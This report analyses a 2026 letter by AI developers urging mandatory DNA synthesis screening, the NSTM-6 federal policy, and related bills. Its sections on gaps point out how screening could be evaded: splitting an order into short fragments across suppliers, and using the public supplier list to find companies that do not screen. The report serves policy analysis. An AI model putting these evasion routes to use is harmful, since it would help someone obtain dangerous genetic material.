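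At least one senator, Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff, used the letter within weeks, quoting it on June 24 when he wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. Ossoff pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since President Trump ordered a new or revised screening framework (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). He asked whether Kratsios's office had produced one, what further powers it needed from Congress, and which agencies could best oversee DNA sales, and he requested answers by July 17.

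Ossoff also asked whether the government should regulate AI's use in biology, a question the June letter avoids. He described the danger less carefully than the letter does, writing that AI was "now capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid". AI can design a sequence, but a machine still has to make the DNA, and screening depends on that step.

### What shaped the letter

#### Voluntary screening and the missing federal rule

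The gaps in voluntary screening are the best-documented influence on the letter. The letter praises the companies that founded the consortium in 2009 and says that many of the largest providers already screen, but it never says outright that the voluntary system has failed. Saying so would have been awkward for the consortium's chair, who signed the letter.

The organizers and signatories were blunter about voluntary measures outside the letter. IFP wrote that two decades of promoting them had not produced enough coverage. In 2025, it had tested the system by having a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome delivered to a shared office, and the seller asked no questions. Gammack called the consortium's rules useful but "largely an honor system", because a company that skips screening may win the order. Wormuth, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote that voluntary measures can leave dangerous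 gaps.

Two of the signatories had sounded more satisfied in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019), which described an industry that had worked proactively on safety since it began making gene-length DNA. Emily Leproust is the chief executive of Twist. The two positions are compatible, since a company can be proud of its own screening and still want a law that makes its competitors do the same.

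The size of the screening gap depends on whether one counts orders or providers. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, while only a small fraction of known providers have been found to have screening that outsiders can identify. Both can be true because the largest companies fill most of the orders and usually screen them. But an attacker can choose where to order, so the number of companies that don't screen matters more than their share of sales.

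Calls for Congress to act also predated the AI companies' letter. NSCEB, the biotechnology commission that advises Congress, warned in *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) that voluntary guidance might be inadequate. It recommended that Congress put one body in charge of gene synthesis security, with basic requirements and exercises to check that companies met them.

Ball, who worked on revising the screening requirements while he was in government, connects the letter to the missed federal deadlines. He wrote in June that the work was nine months behind schedule and that he didn't know what had happened to it after he left. He added that "Congress acting is better anyway." A statute would last longer than either president's framework did, because a new president can't revoke it. Ball gives his own reasons for signing and doesn't claim to speak for Altman or Amodei.

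#### The word "patchwork"

OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 also warned of a patchwork of laws, and Kwon, who wrote it, signed the June letter too. The Maryland Tech Council had used the phrase against a DNA screening bill three years before Kwon did, so the wording may not have originated with OpenAI. Gammack makes the same complaint, writing that customers could easily avoid any one state's rules.

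Kwon's letter used the patchwork argument to oppose a state bill, whereas the June letter uses it to encourage states to adopt matching bills. In September, OpenAI endorsed a California bill on DNA screening, which is consistent with the June letter's position.

#### The developers' warnings about biology

The letter's reasoning about AI closely follows Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate that AI might supply hard-to-find biological knowledge within two to three years. But the letter, which he signed when that period was almost over, is more cautious and calls the evidence mixed.

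By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also included biological risks in their safety frameworks. Because they had said publicly that their products might create these risks, they would have found it hard to justify opposing a check on DNA orders.

Others had also taken up the warning. OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons* describes a 2024 initiative by more than 90 scientists, many of whom used AI to design proteins. Wormuth's organization had cited warnings from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when it called for joint work on AI and biology. This is good evidence that the developers' warnings influenced the wider campaign. It is reasonable to infer that the warnings led each company to sign this letter, but the letter doesn't give the companies' individual motives.

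#### The disagreement over rules for AI models

The leading developers had never agreed on a law to govern their own models and had split over both SB 1047 and federal preemption. The letter on DNA screening let them avoid these disputes, because a company could sign it without taking a position on liability, licenses or open models.

Some of the signatories' remarks fit this explanation. Wentzel called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and the letter calls itself a rare moment of agreement among groups often at odds. But neither Wentzel nor the letter says the developers chose DNA because they had failed to agree on AI.

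OpenAI and Anthropic kept asking for rules on their models while supporting DNA screening, which suggests they didn't want screening as a substitute. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI published a plan for federal vetting of AI models the same week as the letter, and it was stricter than the one in a recent executive order by President Trump. Amodei published his own call for binding rules that month. DNA screening was easy to agree on, which probably explains why so many rivals signed one letter. Biosecurity experts and DNA companies had already been working on the proposal for years.

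### The criticisms

#### It shifts the burden to another industry

Quiroz-Gutierrez described the AI executives as asking for safeguards against a threat that "their own technology has helped create". The duties in the letter fall on other people:

| Group | Duties the letter proposes |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA | Check sequences, verify customers and keep records |
| Makers of benchtop synthesizers | Check synthesis requests and verify customers |
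| AI developers | None |

Scientists would also have to prove that they had a good reason for ordering a suspicious sequence.

The DNA companies' support is the best reply. Gammack acknowledges that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, but he still wants Congress to require it. His argument is less persuasive when applied to companies that don't screen now, which would face most of the new expense.

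OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to their separate requests for rules on AI models. The objection is stronger against Meta, which fought SB 1047 and whose chief AI officer was now asking Congress to impose duties on someone else. All the developers could have offered to help with the cost. IFP argues that free screening tools paid for by philanthropists would make a mandate easier to pass, but the letter doesn't ask AI companies to contribute to them.

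#### Dangerous sequences are hard to define

Opponents say that deciding which combinations of nucleic acids are dangerous is subjective, according to Quartz, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. The letter relies on the term "sequences of concern" but leaves others to define it. A definition that is too broad will delay vaccine researchers' harmless orders, and one that is too narrow will let dangerous orders through.

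Gammack accepts much of this, because software that looks for known pathogens can miss a sequence that AI has redesigned. He wants future software to predict what a sequence does. That could catch more threats, but it might make the definition harder to agree on, because two programs could predict different things about the same sequence.

However, companies already have to make these judgments, each in its own way. Hovde and colleagues interviewed DNA companies and their customers, and nearly all of them said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as good enough. Companies couldn't tell whether they were spending too much, and scientists couldn't predict which orders a company would question or what paperwork it would accept. A national standard would give everyone the same rule to follow until regulators updated it, though the scientific uncertainty would remain.

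#### Small companies bear the costs

Quartz also reports the objection that compliance could burden smaller companies, which is a version of the regulatory capture argument.

Hovde and colleagues think regulatory capture is unlikely. They argue that small DNA companies compete mainly by making long or difficult sequences, which is expensive, so screening is a small part of their costs. Startups often work closely with each customer and learn who is ordering and why. Regulators could accept simple documentation of that process instead of requiring an automated screening system.

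Checking customers also seems affordable. At the per-customer costs IFP cites, a company with 2,000 customers would spend about $28,000 on human reviewers, or about $2,400 with AI assistance. But these figures exclude the specialists who examine suspicious sequences, and paying them can cost more than the software.

Hovde and colleagues are not neutral, since Hovde and Weathers work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. The report bases its claim of broad industry support on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favor of a law. Hovde and colleagues also argue that a mandate would add little cost for companies serving federally funded researchers, because Trump's 2025 order already required those researchers to buy from companies that screen. But the government had not issued the rules needed to carry out that order, so the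 extra cost could be larger than they suggest.

For society as a whole, the costs look easier to justify. Both IFP and Hovde and colleagues cite a British analysis that found £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. Most of the benefits come from preventing disasters that might never happen, so the figure depends on estimates of how likely they are. But the costs would exceed the benefits only if the analysts had overestimated the benefits by more than a factor of three and a half.

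#### Screening alone is not enough

The letter's supporters agree with its critics that more than a mandate is needed. Gammack wrote that "regulation alone will not be enough", and IFP calls a mandate the first and most important step in a larger program. IFP also wants realistic tests of whether companies catch dangerous orders, cheaper ways to check customers, and security for benchtop machines. It counted fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

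An American law would also leave regulation of much of the world's DNA supply to other governments. By IFP's count, a third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are in China and a quarter are in the United States. Hovde and colleagues report that only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the US government's voluntary screening framework, though others belong to the consortium and say they screen. Hovde and colleagues propose requiring any company that sells to American customers to meet American standards. That would cover orders shipped to the United States, but someone could still buy DNA and use it abroad, and an epidemic that started there could spread to America.

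Wormuth wants screening to be one layer among several. She also suggests managed access, which would limit who can use the biological tools that are easiest to misuse. Companies that build AI tools of that kind would have to do some of the checking themselves.

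## What has happened since the letter?

Five months after the letter, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding. The new policy is stricter than the framework it replaced, but it doesn't cover people who buy DNA with private money. Only Congress can close that gap nationwide, and neither of the two main bills had become law by mid-November 2026. Most of the policy's important features are older than the letter, so the AI developers can claim little credit for them.

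### How the new policy works

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025, and it was 15 months late.

Because of the delay, companies were still unsure in October what they would have to do. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice on a health department website, agencies would revise or replace President Biden's framework. But Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on October 2 as though the framework's second stage would still begin on October 13. Companies would then have to detect sequences with dangerous functions, even those that don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

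Two accounts explain how NSTM-6 works: NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from a company that trains researchers in compliance. The system has five steps:

1. The federal measurement agency, NIST, writes the screening standards and maintains the list of sequences of concern. It also tests the "screeners" that compare orders with that list, and verifies those that pass.
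2. A supplier that wants to sell to federal grantees sends each of their orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener. It also checks the customer, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.
3. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of the companies that meet these conditions, called Adherent Suppliers.
4. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, including an institution that gets part of another's grant, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies on the list.
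5. Agencies enforce the rule by withholding money from grantees that break it.

Under Biden's framework, suppliers could vouch for themselves. NIST will now send test orders to screeners and suppliers to see whether they catch dangerous sequences. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*.

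Endy also doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes the agency's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST can't verify screeners on schedule, suppliers can't qualify, and the government will have to postpone the rule or leave its own scientists with nowhere to buy DNA.

NSTM-6 also sets out how to screen DNA that customers make on benchtop machines, which the letter left open. The machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that laboratories already own many older ones, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks.

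### Two orders for the same gene

Suppose that in November 2027, a month after the policy takes full effect, two customers order the same 1,200-nucleotide gene from a dangerous virus.

The first is a university laboratory with a federal grant. It picks a supplier from the public list, and the supplier sends the sequence to a verified screener. The screener flags the gene and reports the order to a federal authority such as the FBI. The supplier then checks that the laboratory is real and has a good reason to work on the virus. It ships the gene if the answers are satisfactory and reports its concern if they aren't. The supplier keeps the record for at least eight years.

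The second customer is paying with private money and can go to a supplier that isn't on the list. NSTM-6 does not require that supplier to screen the sequence, check the customer or keep a record. According to NTI, NSTM-6 doesn't even require listed suppliers to screen orders from private customers.

In practice, some private orders will probably go through the same checks. A supplier that sells to both kinds of customer has a reason to join the list and may find it simpler to use one procedure for everybody than to run two. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes companies will do this. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would look for that kind of supplier.

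The public list could help an attacker find a supplier that does not screen orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out four goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. One is that a malicious customer should not be able to tell easily which companies might let an order through. Another is that 90 percent of suppliers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Scientists need a public list to know where they may buy, but an attacker can use the same list to target the companies missing from it. Some of those companies will screen anyway, so the list is only a rough guide. A law that covered every supplier would make it much less useful to an attacker.

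Esvelt also worries about the 50-nucleotide minimum, which affects both kinds of customer. Someone could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. The 1,200-nucleotide gene would take at least 25 pieces, and more if they had to overlap. Joining them takes skill, and beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled to assemble DNA, so the minimum is a bigger weakness against a trained biologist than against a novice. Gronvall adds that a biologist can alter an existing organism's DNA without ordering a gene.

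### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on January 29, 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to anyone in the United States, regardless of who pays.

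| Provision | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and, through them, their suppliers | Every company that sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Minimum length | 50 nucleotides | None in the bill |
| Customer checks | Required for suppliers on the list | Identity and legitimacy; faster review for established institutions; exemptions for clearly harmless products |
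| Record retention | At least eight years | No period in the bill |
| Testing | NIST verifies screeners and sends test orders to screeners and suppliers | Audits and test orders at random intervals |
| Penalties | Immediate loss of funding; up to five years without federal money | Court orders; damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for a company |
| Start date | In stages, with full effect in October 2027 | Rules due within a year of enactment |

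Auditors would need some records to check a company's past orders, but the bill would let the Commerce Department decide what companies must keep and for how long. This is surprising, because the letter's title calls for both screening and recordkeeping. NSTM-6 is closer to the letter on recordkeeping.

S. 3741 goes further than the letter on dangerous sequences split across several orders. It would let companies report suspicious orders, without exposing customers' private data, to a shared system that checks for pieces of the same dangerous sequence. But the system would receive only orders that might contain a sequence of concern, so a piece too short to look suspicious might never reach it, even though the bill sets no minimum length.

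S. 3741 penalizes suppliers, while NSTM-6 puts most of the pressure on buyers. The bill's $750,000 penalty may do little to deter a large supplier. Under NSTM-6, a university that receives $100 million a year from the government could lose up to $500 million over five years, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A penalty that large should make universities careful, although officials may hesitate to impose it for one scientist's mistake. Esvelt expects the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

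As introduced, the Senate bill (S. 3741) also has no clause on state laws, so it would not expressly stop states from adding their own requirements, although the letter's signatories wanted to avoid a patchwork of differing rules. It would not cover American companies that sell only to foreign customers, and NTI wants the final law to cover them.

#### The House bill

The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. Its sponsors introduced it on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its official title refers to the security of DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it would regulate sales directly rather than through research grants. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* mentions a "narrower House bill" from August Pfluger, a Texas Republican,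 and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat. That is probably the same bill, but the title and this short description don't give enough detail to compare its terms with the Senate bill's.

#### Will either bill pass?

NTI thinks both bills have strengths and wants their sponsors to combine them. It wants the combined bill to require the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year, as S. 3741 would, and NIST to test screeners against sequences designed by AI. NTI is optimistic about a merger, but it is not a neutral forecaster, because it supports a mandate and its president signed the letter.

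Neither bill had become law when NTI published its proposal on November 12, and the proposal was already aimed at the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Both bills will expire then unless this Congress passes them first. The letter had asked Congress to act "this session", so by December Congress had about a month left to do so. Mehta and Hopkins list congressional gridlock among the main obstacles to a screening law, even though the idea has support from both parties and the DNA industry.

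If Congress passed S. 3741 in March 2027, the rules would be due by March 2028, about five months after NSTM-6 takes full effect. Until the rules were issued, suppliers' checks on sales to private buyers would remain voluntary. A president can revise NSTM-6 without Congress, as Trump did with Biden's framework.

The risk of waiting depends on how quickly AI makes biological attacks easier, and newer research has made the 2025 laboratory trial less reassuring. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with AI. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that bad advice from the models had held beginners back, as had a lack of hands-on skill, so more accurate models may remove part of the barrier.

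### California's bill

California's AB 1864 would require DNA suppliers in the state to screen orders and customers. Gammack, the DNA company executive who signed the letter, described the bill as similar to S. 3741.

The bill Gammack mentions is probably the DNA screening bill that OpenAI endorsed in September. Gammack and OpenAI both wrote before the bill's outcome was known, so their accounts don't show whether it became law.

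A state law of this kind could do more after NSTM-6 because states now have one federal standard to copy. In June, the guidelines that the letter wanted them to copy conflicted with each other. If a state applied the federal standard to every order, the private buyer in the earlier example would face much the same checks in that state as the university. The buyer could still look for a supplier that the state's law didn't cover.

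### Did the AI developers follow up?

OpenAI went beyond signing the letter and endorsed a state bill that would impose legal requirements on DNA companies. Two years earlier, it had opposed AI safety legislation in the same state.

Dario Amodei raised biological weapons again that month in a speech to the UN Security Council. The requests that news outlets reported were about AI itself, and they support the letter's warning more than the remedy it proposes.

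Lobbying reports are a better test of whether Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI worked for a screening law, because companies have to list the bills they lobby on. S. 3741 was introduced in January, so a company that listed it in the first quarter was interested in it before the letter. A company that first listed it in the second or third quarter may have been following up on signing the letter. H.R. 10197 could not appear by number until the third-quarter reports, which cover July to September.

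Press summaries of these reports can't settle the question because they mention only a few prominent subjects and leave out most bills. Even the full reports would not show which side a company took. But a company whose chief executive had publicly asked for mandatory screening would have trouble explaining why it had lobbied against it.

### Which events did the letter influence?

Trump ordered a new or revised framework 13 months before the letter, so the letter can't have caused the decision to write NSTM-6. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) linked S. 3741 to the same order's request for legislation in a January summary, more than four months before the letter.

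The contents of NSTM-6 also come from older sources. The 50-nucleotide minimum was in Biden's framework, the eight-year record-keeping rule came from the DNA industry consortium, and the threat of five years without federal funding was in Trump's order. The letter doesn't propose any of these numbers.

The letter more plausibly affected the timing. Senator Jon Ossoff quoted it on June 24 when he asked the White House science office why the policy was so late, and the office's work became public 19 weeks later. But officials were already working on the requirements before the letter appeared, and other events that summer gave them reasons to hurry. ChinaTalk argues that biosecurity had largely dropped off the administration's agenda, and that officials took AI's dangers more seriously after the government's brief ban on Anthropic's Fable model and the break-in at Hugging Face.

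H.R. 10197 is the bill most likely to have resulted from the letter, since its sponsors introduced it almost three months afterward. Timing is weak evidence, however, because H.R. 3029 also advanced soon after the letter, even though its sponsors had introduced it in April 2025. Its revised text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), is dated June 9, six days after the letter, and House leaders scheduled it for the floor in the week of July 20. The bill also takes a different approach from the one the signatories wanted. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes it as supporting voluntary standards and strengthening biosecurity "without regulation".
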